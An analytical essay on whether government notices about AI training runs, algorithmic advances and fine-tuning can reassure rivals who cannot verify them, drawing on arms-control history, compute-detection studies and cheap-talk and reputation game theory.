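# Can AI notifications reassure a rival who cannot check them?

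## Why some AI events cannot be checked from outside, and what a notice of them could do

A notification, or notice, is a statement by one government to another that an event has happened, is planned or has not happened. The United States and the Soviet Union began to exchange notices of missile launches, accidents and exercises during the Cold War. Diplomats class such notices as confidence-building measures, along with hotlines, data exchanges and observer visits, which states use to try to reduce uncertainty about one another. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of AI companies and academics that proposed hotlines and incident sharing for AI. A government that received a launch notice could usually find out for itself whether the notice was true, but this is often not possible with AI.

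### What radar and satellites can confirm

The model for such notices is a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice stays valid for four days. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption of the agreement since it took effect. The receiver can check every item in a notice against its own early-warning systems.

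An episode in January 1995 shows how much depends on those systems. Norwegian and American scientists had told thirty countries, including Russia, that they would launch a research rocket. According to the US military's European Command (EUCOM), nobody passed this on to the Russian radar technicians. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station picked up an object whose altitude and range seemed to match those of an American Trident missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The alarm ended without any help from the notice, when Russian observers used radar to watch the rocket head away from their airspace and concluded that it posed no threat.

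A launch notice therefore only has to help its receiver interpret a trace that will appear on the screens anyway. Disagreements about launch notices tend to concern timing and detail. When China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific on 6 July 2026, a US official complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and contained too little information, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by alleging double standards. Neither government disputed that the launch had taken place. A month later, 41 states asked nuclear powers to announce the missile class, launch window, launch area and planned trajectory a day in advance, according to Gokce's *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (2026).

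A very large training run is the AI event that comes closest to a launch. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model, which means fitting it to its data, may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Researchers commonly count such chips in units of Nvidia's H100. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of chips draws about as much as a small city, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

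How visible a site is depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked through the physical signs:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents a facility draws some 10 megawatts and carries large cooling towers or chillers that look odd on so small a building. Satellites can mostly find it.
- At 1,000 the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
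- At 100 everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and no distinctive outward sign remains.

They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of open data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) judges that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than hiding it on the sea floor or in a mine.

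A satellite image of a data centre shows only that a state could carry out a large training run, because the same chips also serve customers and run experiments. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that it is probably difficult to tell what chips are doing from unintrusive measurements such as power consumption if they belong to a government with something to hide. A rival can still partly check a notice of a large run, because a state without such a data centre would struggle to make the claim believable.

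### What an algorithmic advance and a fine-tuning run leave behind

An algorithmic advance is a new method that gets more capability from the same computing power, or "compute". It may be a different arrangement of the neural network, a better rule for adjusting it during training, or a quicker way of doing the same arithmetic. Its inventors end up with an idea, some code and a record of experiments.

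Those experiments can require very little computation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used the original papers to estimate how much computation it took to develop 36 methods used in two openly documented model families, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed a negligible amount. About half of the 36 could still have been developed if everyone had been limited to eight H100 chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight older chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

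Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and later confirmation at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that some methods look modest in small trials and prove useful only in large ones, so developers must use a lot of compute before they know how well a method works. Scher concludes that researchers who test ideas at scale become easier to detect. But this probably helps a rival less than it seems to. If the trend in Barnett's catalogue continues to 2028, the median new method will need around 1,000 H100s, few enough that the facility could still pass for a hospital. A state with large known data centres can also run the confirming tests there, among thousands of other jobs.

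Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a year of progress does as much for a state as tripling its data centres, but satellite images would show no new buildings.

A fine-tuning run is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training took. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that pre-training, the expensive stage, usually comes first and gives a model broad abilities, and fine-tuning on specially chosen data then adapts it to a use such as mathematics or to human preferences. Fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks, and a rival might worry about one such task, breaking into networks. In every case the paper charts, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute. One percent of a run that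 used 100,000 chips for three months is 1,000 chips for the same three months. The model and the data centre already exist, and the run produces a new set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For the top open models, these take up about a terabyte. Barnett warns that the compute gap between the two stages may close as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Larger fine-tuning runs would need larger sites, but a rival looking at those sites would still not know which model the chips were training, or for what.

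So both events are uncheckable, meaning that when the notice arrives, a rival cannot confirm by its own means that they happened or what they involved. A false notice could still be uncovered months or years later. Scher lists 28 ways in which governments might verify limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities, and some of these could expose it. The exposure probability is the chance that this happens.

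### Admissions, denials and pledges

A government's temptation to lie in such a notice depends on whether it is admitting, denying or promising something.

Suppose a state announces that it has found a method that halves the cost of training. The rival then learns where to look and may speed up its own work. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to enter security arrangements that demand much openness about their capabilities. A state with a real lead may therefore keep quiet, or admit a small advance to hide a large one. A state that is behind may be tempted to claim a breakthrough it has not made, since the claim might discourage a competitor, strengthen its position in negotiations or keep allies from drifting away. The rival can hardly check such a claim, because the most direct proof would be to hand over the method, and no state with a valuable method wants to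 do that. Even a true admission is awkward as reassurance, because the rival learns that the sender is stronger than it thought and can take comfort only from the sender's choice to tell it.

A state that did run the training in question has the strongest reason to say "we ran no such training", and an honest state can offer little to support the same denial. Barnett points out that governments that refuse to let inspectors into military data centres may also refuse access to classified research, and that this difficulty arises whether or not a secret programme exists.

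A pledge concerns future use, for instance that a model will never be used to attack the other side's power grid, so there is no fact yet to check when a government makes it. The government may be tempted to promise restraint now, benefit while the rival lowers its guard, and decide later whether to keep its word. A sincere government may also fall or change its mind. Some pledges cannot be checked even after the sender has kept them. Barnett writes that once a model exists, it could be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy is gone, because weights are so easy to copy.

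### How far a notice should move a rival

Ngô Di Lân, in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, describes reassurance as credibly signalling benign intentions. He recalls strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot deters only if the other side believes it won't be shot if it stops. Game theorists formalise this by giving each player a type, a fact about that player that the other side cannot see. Here the two types are a restrained state, which would not use an AI lead against its rival, and an exploitative state, which would. A notice's reassurance value depends on how much it raises the rival's belief that the sender is restrained, and on whether that changes what the rival does.

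Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *p* be the rival's belief, before any notice, that the sender is restrained. Let *r* be the probability that a restrained state would send this notice, and *e* the probability that an exploitative state would. After receiving the notice, the rival should believe that the sender is restrained with probability

*p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *e*).

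Suppose a rival starts out 60% confident that the sender is restrained. If restrained and exploitative states would send the notice equally often, *r* and *e* cancel and the belief stays at 60%, however warm the wording. Now suppose restrained states send it 90% of the time and exploitative ones 45%. Out of 100 hypothetical states, 60 are restrained and 54 of those send the notice, while 40 are exploitative and 18 of those send it. Restrained states send 54 of the 72 notices, so the rival's belief rises to 75%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters for this change. Restrained states are twice as likely to send the notice, so the odds that the sender is restrained double from 3:2 to 3:1.

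The 15-point rise matters only if it changes what the rival does. Suppose the rival will slow its own programme only if it is at least 70% sure that the sender is restrained. If relaxing towards a restrained state brings a gain *G* and relaxing towards an exploitative one brings a loss *L*, relaxing is worthwhile once this belief exceeds *L* / (*L* + *G*), so a 70% threshold corresponds to a loss a little more than twice the gain. A rise from 60% to 75% passes this threshold. If exploitative states had sent the notice 60% of the time instead of 45%, the belief would have reached only 69%, and the rival would not have slowed down. A more suspicious rival that started at 40% would reach only 57% after the more informative notice, still below the threshold.

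A notice can reassure a rival only if failing to receive one would worry it. In the example, 6 restrained states and 22 exploitative ones send nothing, so a rival that expected a notice and got none should lower its estimate that the state is restrained to about 21%.

The rates of 90% and 45% are assumptions, and they don't explain why an exploitative state would hold back from sending a notice. Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. A bare notice of an uncheckable event looks very much like cheap talk. If an exploitative state profits from being believed, it will send the notice as readily as a restrained one, and the rival is back at 60%. In the limiting case, called a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and listeners rightly ignore them. This outcome sustains itself because senders who are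 ignored have no reason to choose their words with care. Cheap talk can still convey some truth, however, because two states may share enough interests.

A costly signal is an act or statement that a state of one type would lose too much by copying or betraying. To separate the types, the loss must be greater than what an exploitative state would gain from misplaced trust and smaller than what a restrained state gains from deserved trust. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors might qualify, because a state with a secret programme there would risk losing it. A notice alone offers no such access and puts mainly the sender's standing at risk. A leader who breaks a public pledge may face an audience cost, a penalty imposed by voters, colleagues or other governments, and a state caught in a false denial may find that others disregard its later notices. These penalties apply only if the truth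 comes out. A government tempted to lie will discount them by the probability of exposure, which may be very low for a method developed on eight chips.

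## Game theory of messages that cost nothing

If false notices never come to light, a government faces no penalty for lying, and it has a reason to be honest only if it likes how the rival will respond to the truth. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much of the truth gets through in this situation when the two sides' interests only partly overlap.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her ability when her employer does not. If she would be bored in an easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in a hard one when it is low, she tells the truth, and the employer can believe her. If the hard job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the employer learns nothing. Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to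 believe it only when it is true.

### Understating an algorithmic advance

Rival governments will often be somewhere between Sally's two situations. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models that middle ground. A sender knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both.

Suppose a government notifies a rival of an algorithmic advance whose size is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (no gain) to 1 (the largest gain anyone thinks possible). The rival wants its response, such as how far to speed up its own programme, to match the true size, and its loss grows with the square of its error. The government wants the rival to respond as if the advance were 0.1 smaller than it is, because it wants the rival to stay calm but not to be so badly informed that it starts a conflict it would lose. Economists call this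 0.1 the bias.

Exact figures cannot stay credible here. If the rival took them at face value, a government with an advance of 0.5 would announce 0.4. A rival that knew this would add 0.1 to whatever it heard, the government would then announce 0.3, and so on until the figures meant nothing. Vague messages can stay credible because they are too broad for the government to understate its advance by a small amount.

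With a bias of 0.1, the vocabulary has two words. Governments with an advance below 0.7 call it "ordinary", and governments above 0.7 call it "large". A rival that hears "ordinary" estimates the size at 0.35, the middle of that range, and a rival that hears "large" estimates it at 0.85. A government whose advance is 0.8 would like the rival to believe 0.7. "Ordinary" would make the estimate 0.35 too low and "large" would make it only 0.15 too high, so the government admits the advance is large. A government at exactly 0.7 wants an estimate of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no preference between the two words. That is why the boundary is at 0.7.

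Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule for this case in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT. Each range must be wider than the next by four times the bias, here 0.4. Ranges of 0.7 and 0.3 fit on the scale, but a third word would need a third range, and three ranges would take up more than 1.2.

How much has the rival learned? Before any message its best estimate is 0.5, and its average squared error, or variance, is 1/12, about 0.083. Within a range of width *w* the variance is *w*²/12. The rival ends up in the wide range 70% of the time and in the narrow one 30% of the time, so its average variance falls to (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, about 0.031. The two words have removed 63% of it. The same arithmetic for other biases gives the following:

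| How much smaller the sender wants the advance to look | Messages that survive | Cut-offs | Share of the rival's variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | three | 0.53 and 0.87 | 81% |
| 0.1 | two | 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.2 | two | 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | none | none | 0% |

As the bias grows, the range of advances that governments will admit to be "large" shrinks, and at 0.25 its width reaches zero.

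The rival learns more from "large" than from "ordinary". "Large" narrows the size of the advance to a band 0.3 wide, while "ordinary" covers everything from no advance to one of 0.69. So an alarming notice is fairly precise and a reassuring one is vague, though most notices are meant to reassure.

The sender also gains from being understood. Averaged over all sizes of advance, its loss equals the rival's variance plus the square of the bias, which is 0.093 if the rival ignores every message and 0.041 if the two words inform the rival. A government that does not yet know what its researchers will find therefore has reason to agree on such a vocabulary beforehand.

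### When the rival ignores everything

Nothing forces the two governments to use their words this way. An outcome is an equilibrium if neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, and Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages. They also think this outcome is absurd in cases like Sally's first one, where the two people share a language and neither has a reason to lie. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

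A test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008, and that Wolitzky describes, gives a more formal reason to expect the informative outcome. An equilibrium fails the test if the sender with the most embarrassing fact would gain by confessing, supposing it could make the confession believable. In the example, that sender is the government with an advance of 1. Its confession ought to be believable because nobody in the model wants to look more advanced than it is. Babbling, in which the rival ignores all messages, fails the test. The rival's estimate stays at 0.5 and the government would like it to be 0.9, so a confession, which moves the estimate to 1, brings it much closer to what the government wants. With the two words in use, the estimate is already 0.85, which is closer to 0.9 than 1 is, so the government doesn't want to confess. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the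 most messages passes. Chen, Kartik and Sobel justify the test by assuming, among other things, a tiny cost of lying, or a tiny chance that the sender is naively honest and the receiver naively trusting. Both assumptions seem modest when applied to governments.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. It is harder to say whether rivals in AI have so small a bias. As in Sally's second situation, a government may want its advance to look as small as possible whatever its size, because a rival that believes nothing has happened will not race to catch up. If one message makes the rival believe in a smaller advance, every government will send that message, and the rival will learn nothing from it.

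Such a government might still convey something by making a comparison. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, no matter which. The seller can't credibly call both excellent, but it can credibly say which is better, since it gains nothing by lying about that. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a government might credibly tell a rival that it made more progress this year in one field than in another. This fails if the rival fears progress in one of the fields much more, because the sender would then always claim more progress in the other. Wolitzky also doubts how robust such results are, since they need a sender that is exactly indifferent between its messages. Repeated exchanges may add a little more. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that long conversations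 can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has information to share.

### Aumann's objection to pledges

Whether a government keeps a pledge may depend on what it expects its rival to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that pledges can be empty even when both governments would like to keep them.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reproduces Aumann's game. In terms of AI, two governments each choose to hold back or press ahead. Each scores 9 if both hold back and 7 if both press ahead. If only one presses ahead, it scores 8 and the other scores 0. A government does best to hold back if it is sure its rival will (9 instead of 8), and to press ahead if it expects its rival to (7 instead of 0). If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back scores 9*q* on average and pressing ahead scores 7 + *q*, so holding back is better only if *q*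 is above 7/8.

Each government now announces its plan before acting. A government that secretly intends to press ahead scores 8 if the rival holds back and 7 if it does not. It wants the rival to hold back, just as a sincere government does, so both kinds announce restraint. In the Bayesian terms of the previous section, restrained and exploitative states send the notice equally often, and the rival's belief does not change. Aumann concluded that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do".

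Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but doubt his conclusion. The pledge is not self-signalling, since a liar also wants the rival to believe it. But it is what they call self-committing, because a government that thinks the rival believes its pledge does best by keeping it. They suspect that talk would do a good deal to bring the two sides to the better outcome. Farrell had already suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if a government decides what to do before choosing its words, but that the answer is much less clear if it speaks first. Charness's laboratory tests broadly supported that distinction.

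A government that denies a fine-tuning run has already decided whether to carry it out, so Aumann's argument applies most strongly to its denial. A government that pledges not to start one can still choose, and it has a reason to keep the pledge if the rival seems to believe it. A rival may therefore give some credence to a pledge even if it would give none to a denial.

### How a few aggressive states can start a race

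In Aumann's game, each government knows the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, dropped that assumption and found that an arms race can be certain even when almost nobody wants one, and that cheap talk can almost entirely prevent it.

Two governments choose at the same time whether to arm or hold back. In the AI case, arming might mean turning an advance the rival cannot check into a capability aimed at that rival. The payoffs depend on the cost of arming, *c*, which includes money, political trouble and moral reluctance. They also depend on the loss from holding back while the rival arms, *d*, and the prize for being the only one to arm, *μ*.

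| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Government arms** | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| **Government holds back** | −*d* | 0 |

Each government knows its own *c* but not the other's, so *c* is its type. Every possible *c* is smaller than *d*, so any government would rather arm than be the only one not to arm. A government with *c* below *μ* arms whatever the rival does, and is the model's closest match to the exploitative state of the previous section. All the others would prefer that both sides hold back.

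If a government puts the chance that its rival arms at *p*, arming is worthwhile when

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*) × *μ* + *p* × *d*.

Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, with *d* = 1 and *μ* = 0.00023. Only governments with a cost below 0.00023, about one in 2,200 (0.046%), are bound to arm. But every other government knows they exist. With *p* = 0.00046 in the formula, arming becomes worthwhile up to a cost of about 0.00069, which raises the share that arms to 0.14%. Governments with slightly higher costs can work that out too, so the share rises to 0.32% and then to 0.69%. It roughly doubles at each step, reaching 94% at the tenth and 100% at the eleventh.

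No government has to see anything for this to happen, because each can work through the steps on its own. All of them arm, although more than 99.9% would have preferred mutual restraint. An outside observer who knew only that aggressive states were extremely rare would expect restraint.

Whether fear spreads all the way depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of governments whose cost is *c* or lower. The condition is

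*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*.

The left side is what a government with cost *c* expects to lose by holding back if every government with a lower cost arms. The right side is its cost of arming. If the left side is at least as large as the right for every *c*, the next government in line always arms too. In the example, *F*(*c*) is 2*c* and *d* is 1, so the condition is 2*c* ≥ *c*, which always holds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when the condition holds, every government arms in the only equilibrium, for any prize *μ* above zero. They also prove that when it fails, a small enough prize leaves an equilibrium in which some governments hold back.

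The condition fails if few enough governments have a low cost of arming. In the example, 20% of governments have a cost below 0.1. If only 4% did, a government with a cost of exactly 0.1 would expect to lose 0.04 by holding back, which is less than its cost of arming, so it would hold back and the chain would stop there.

The certain arms race therefore rests on strong assumptions. One is wide uncertainty about the rival. If a single government's attitude were common knowledge, the fear could not spread. Baliga and Sjöström say it also could not spread in Kydd's 1997 model, which has only greedy states and states that seek security. With two types, as in the previous section, a restrained state can hold back without talk if exploitative ones are rare enough. Another assumption is that even the most reluctant government would rather arm than fall behind. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström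 2011) gives a formula for what happens if some would not. If the range of costs in the example is widened from 0.5 to 1.25, so that one government in five would never arm, only about 0.09% of governments end up arming.

### Why the toughest governments say "Dove"

Now each government can send one free message, either "Hawk" or "Dove", before it acts. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a code in which aggressive governments say "Hawk" and peaceful ones say "Dove" fails, and that everyone still arms. Saying "Hawk" gives a rival a reason to arm, and the most aggressive governments most want to arm against a rival that hasn't, so they would rather say "Dove".

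In the code that works, the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments use the same word:

- Very tough governments, with costs below a lower cut-off *c*ᴸ, say "Dove" and then arm.
- Fairly tough governments, with costs between *c*ᴸ and an upper cut-off *c*ᴴ, say "Hawk". They then hold back if the rival also says "Hawk" and arm if it says "Dove".
- Normal governments, with costs above *c*ᴴ, say "Dove". They then hold back if the rival also says "Dove" and arm if it says "Hawk".

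Two equations fix the cut-offs:

[*F*(*c*ᴴ) − *F*(*c*ᴸ)] × *c*ᴸ = [1 − *F*(*c*ᴴ)] × *μ*

[1 − 2 × (*F*(*c*ᴴ) − *F*(*c*ᴸ))] × *c*ᴴ = *F*(*c*ᴸ) × *d*

The first describes a government that does equally well by saying "Hawk" or by saying "Dove" and then arming. Saying "Hawk" saves it the cost of arming whenever it meets another fairly tough government, while saying "Dove" lets it arm unopposed whenever it meets a normal one. The second describes a government that does equally well by saying "Hawk" or by sincerely saying "Dove". If it says "Hawk", it has to arm more often, but if it says "Dove", it risks trusting a very tough rival.

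For the example, the solution is *c*ᴸ ≈ 0.0100 and *c*ᴴ ≈ 0.0210, which makes 2.0% of governments very tough, 2.2% fairly tough and 95.8% normal. Both sides of the first equation, 0.0219 × 0.01005 and 0.958 × 0.00023, come to 0.00022. Both sides of the second, 0.956 × 0.0210 and 0.0201 × 1, come to 0.0201. Without talk, both governments always arm. With talk, neither arms in the roughly 92% of pairs where both are normal. In just under 4% of pairs, a very tough government arms against a normal one that has trusted it, and in a little over 4%, both arm.

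The messages mean something only if each group prefers its own word. This table shows the expected loss, in thousandths of *d*, for one government from each group:

| Government | Says "Hawk" | Says "Dove", then arms | Says "Dove", holds back if the rival says "Dove" | No talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (*c* = 5) | 4.89 | **4.78** | 20.2 | 5 |
| Fairly tough (*c* = 15) | **14.67** | 14.78 | 20.4 | 15 |
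| Normal (*c* = 250) | 244.5 | 249.8 | **25.6** | 250 |

The very tough government will arm whatever happens, so it wants its rival not to arm, and saying "Dove" achieves this 95.8% of the time. The normal government finds arming so costly that it accepts a 2% risk of betrayal to avoid it. The fairly tough government would arm only if it expected its rival to arm, so it mainly wants to know what the rival will do, and it can find out by saying "Hawk". If both governments say "Hawk", neither arms, because each knows that the other is not very tough. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both arm and neither is surprised. Every group does better than it would without talk, though the very tough gain very little.

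Hearing "Dove" slightly raises the chance that the rival is very tough, from 2.01% to 2.05%. This follows from Bayes' rule, because every very tough government says "Dove" and a few of the others don't. These figures don't support the idea that "Dove" works by showing that the speaker is peaceful.

Talk helps because the fairly tough governments say "Hawk" instead of "Dove". Without talk, the 2% of governments that are very tough would frighten those with arming costs just above 0.010 into arming, these would frighten the next ones, and so on up to 0.5. After both governments say "Dove", each still faces a 2.05% chance that its rival arms, which is an expected loss of about 0.0205. That would be enough to make a government with a cost of 0.015 arm, but such governments said "Hawk". The normal governments that said "Dove" have costs of at least 0.0210 and would rather take the risk, so the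 fear doesn't spread.

This is the most encouraging cheap-talk result for reassurance between states. A notice can move a rival from certain arming to almost certain restraint while barely changing its belief about the sender's character. Nobody has to verify anything, so the result is well suited to events that cannot be checked.

It also depends on some governments being willing to sound tough for very little gain. In the example, a fairly tough government gains at most about a four-thousandth of *d* by saying "Hawk" instead of choosing its best alternative. If voters or allies punished hawkish words, the effect would be much like that of a larger prize for deceit. Adding a penalty of one thousandth of *d* for saying "Hawk" to the two equations lowers the share of pairs that hold back from 92% to about 82%. A government that wants honest notices may therefore do well not to make a scandal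 of the tough ones.

The 92% result is also only one of several possible outcomes. If both governments ignore the messages, everyone arms. Baliga and Sjöström point to another solution of the two equations, in which nearly half of all governments say "Hawk" and only about half of pairs avoid arming. The payoffs and the two words are the same in all three outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the words to mean. Two governments with no history of using such notices would have little basis for those expectations.

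None of these outcomes protects peaceful governments completely. Baliga and Sjöström show that in any cheap-talk equilibrium in which an arms race is not certain, the most aggressive governments sometimes arm against peaceful ones that do not. Preventing this would require the aggressive governments to reveal themselves, which they have no reason to do.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of their three groups. They count Winston Churchill's proposal of a "naval holiday" with Germany before the First World War as a sincere "Dove", and the 1935 agreement in which Hitler accepted a fleet limited to 35% of Britain's as an insincere one. Their "Hawk" is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union and later concluded arms control agreements with it. They assigned these labels knowing the outcomes, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

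### Where the result fails for AI

Talk cannot help if arming is the best choice whatever the rival does. Farrell and Rabin show this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In their version, two partners choose how hard to work. Both score 7 if both make an effort and 6 if neither does, but one who slacks while the other works scores 8 and leaves the other with 5. A promise to work hard is neither self-signalling nor self-committing, and even a partner who believed it would still slack. If rival governments would each develop a dangerous capability even when certain that the other would not, their assurances to one another have no effect in this model. Baliga and Sjöström warn that a large advantage from striking first tends to turn their own game into a prisoner's dilemma.

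The prize for leading has to be well below that point. The example used a prize of 0.00023, less than a four-thousandth of the loss from falling behind. When the same two equations are solved with larger prizes, the benefit shrinks quickly. About 81% of pairs hold back at a prize of about 0.0014, 66% at 0.0059 and 47% at 0.0185. Above roughly 0.0185 the equations have no solution, so with these costs the remedy disappears once the prize reaches about a fiftieth of the loss from falling behind.

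Baliga and Sjöström had in mind weapons that a government wants mainly because it fears being without them, which is probably the most serious limit on applying their model to AI. Being the only state with a much more capable AI system could be worth a great deal in itself, in markets, intelligence and war, and the leader may gain nearly as much as the other side loses. Some AI capabilities fit the model better. For example, a fine-tuning run that produces tools for finding flaws in a state's own networks may be worth having mainly because the rival might have tools for attacking them.

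Talk also fails if the danger comes from a faulty warning system. In an earlier model by Schelling, which Baliga and Sjöström contrast with their own, each side fears that the other will attack because of a false alarm. A sincere "Dove" doesn't help, because neither side doubts the other's intentions and stating them doesn't make a sensor more reliable. Notice of a particular event can prevent a false alarm, as the 1995 notice of the Norwegian research rocket might have done if it had reached the Russian radar crews. But a government can give such notice only if it knows what its rival is about to misread. If an automated system wrongly blames it for an intrusion into the rival's networks, it has nothing to announce beforehand and can only deny the charge afterwards, which a guilty government would also do.

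The model makes two simplifications that matter for notices. First, its messages, "Hawk" and "Dove", state attitudes, while most notices describe events. Second, it assumes that the two governments already agree on what each message means. A notice that a new method has halved training costs could be taken as either "Hawk" or "Dove", depending on what they have come to expect. Baliga and Sjöström also show that a third party's free message can increase the fear that messages between the two sides reduce.

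The model's other simplification is to treat each country as a single decision-maker that knows its own costs and carries out its own plan. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real populations contain groups with very different aims, some of which may not welcome lower tension. Much AI development takes place in private companies, so a government can sincerely say "Dove" without knowing what a laboratory on its own territory is training.

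## Models of reputation when lies rarely come to light

The governments in these cheap-talk models deal with each other only once. Real rivals exchange notices for years, so a government that lies today may not be believed later. Anne Sartori built a theory of diplomacy on this idea in *The Might of the Pen* (2002), and has also tested it on the record of past disputes. Messages in her model are still cheap talk, but the states play the game repeatedly, and their circumstances change from round to round. A state may care little about this year's dispute and be ready to fight over next year's. If its rival catches it bluffing over the minor dispute, it will struggle to be believed over the major one, so it may do better to be honest about the minor one.

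AI notices could work the same way. A rival that has never caught a government giving a false notice has some reason to believe the government when it denies a false accusation. The government may therefore tell the truth about its training runs now to have that credibility later.

### When a lie is worth telling

Let *g* be the one-time gain from a false notice, *v* what a government gains each year when its rival believes its notices, and *q* the exposure probability. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the two sides' dealings will end before then.

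If the rival uncovers the lie and never believes the government again, the government loses *v* next year, which is worth *δv* today, then *δ*²*v* for the year after, and so on. These losses add up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). The government suffers them with probability *q*, so honesty pays if

*g* ≤ *q* × *δ* × *v* / (1 − *δ*).

The condition also covers a government that plans to lie every year, because it faces the same choice again each year that it escapes exposure. Setting *v* to 1 measures everything in years of credibility. The largest lies that the threat of exposure deters are then:

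| Exposure probability | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.05 |

For an uncheckable event, the exposure probability is the chance that a leak, a defector or a later product reveals the lie. There are no good figures for it, so the table uses several values.

With *δ* at 0.9, future credibility is worth nine years of it today. A 50% chance of exposure deters quite large lies, but a 5% chance deters only those worth less than half a year of credibility. A *δ* of 0.5 describes a race that both sides expect to be over soon. Future credibility is then worth only one year of it today, so even certain exposure deters only lies worth that much or less. If both sides knew which year would be the last, the government would have no reason to be honest in that year. The rival would expect this and ignore its notice, so the government would have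 no credibility to protect the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year.

The condition is hardest to meet for the notices that matter most. A government gains little by falsely denying a minor fine-tuning run, so concern for its record may be enough to prevent the lie. But if a run could decide the race, falsely denying it may gain the government more than its credibility could ever be worth. A government could even tell the truth about small matters for years and then rely on that reputation to make one large lie believable.

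The table also assumes that the rival never forgives. Sartori expects a state caught bluffing to do worse only "in the near future". If the rival believes the government again after five years, the limits for *δ* = 0.9 fall from 4.5 to 1.8 and from 0.45 to 0.18.

A lie can come to light long after it was useful. Suppose a false notice has a 5% chance of surfacing in every year that follows, because a defector may come forward at any time. With *δ* at 0.9, the government should then avoid a single lie unless it gains more than 3.1, compared with 0.45 when the 5% risk arises only once. With *δ* at 0.5, the threshold rises only from 0.05 to 0.10. After one undiscovered lie, however, the government has less to lose from a second, because it already expects to lose its credibility at some point. With *δ* at 0.9, a second lie is worthwhile if it gains more than about 1.6.

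### Getting a rival to listen in the first place

A government has credibility to lose only if its rival already believes it. If the rival ignores every notice, *v* is zero and the government loses nothing by lying, which is the babbling equilibrium again. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) gives conditions under which a patient player can escape this. The player announces what it intends to do, and the others don't know whether it is an honest type that never lies or an opportunist that lies freely. If the others are also unsure which actions are open to the player, it can secure a good result in every equilibrium.

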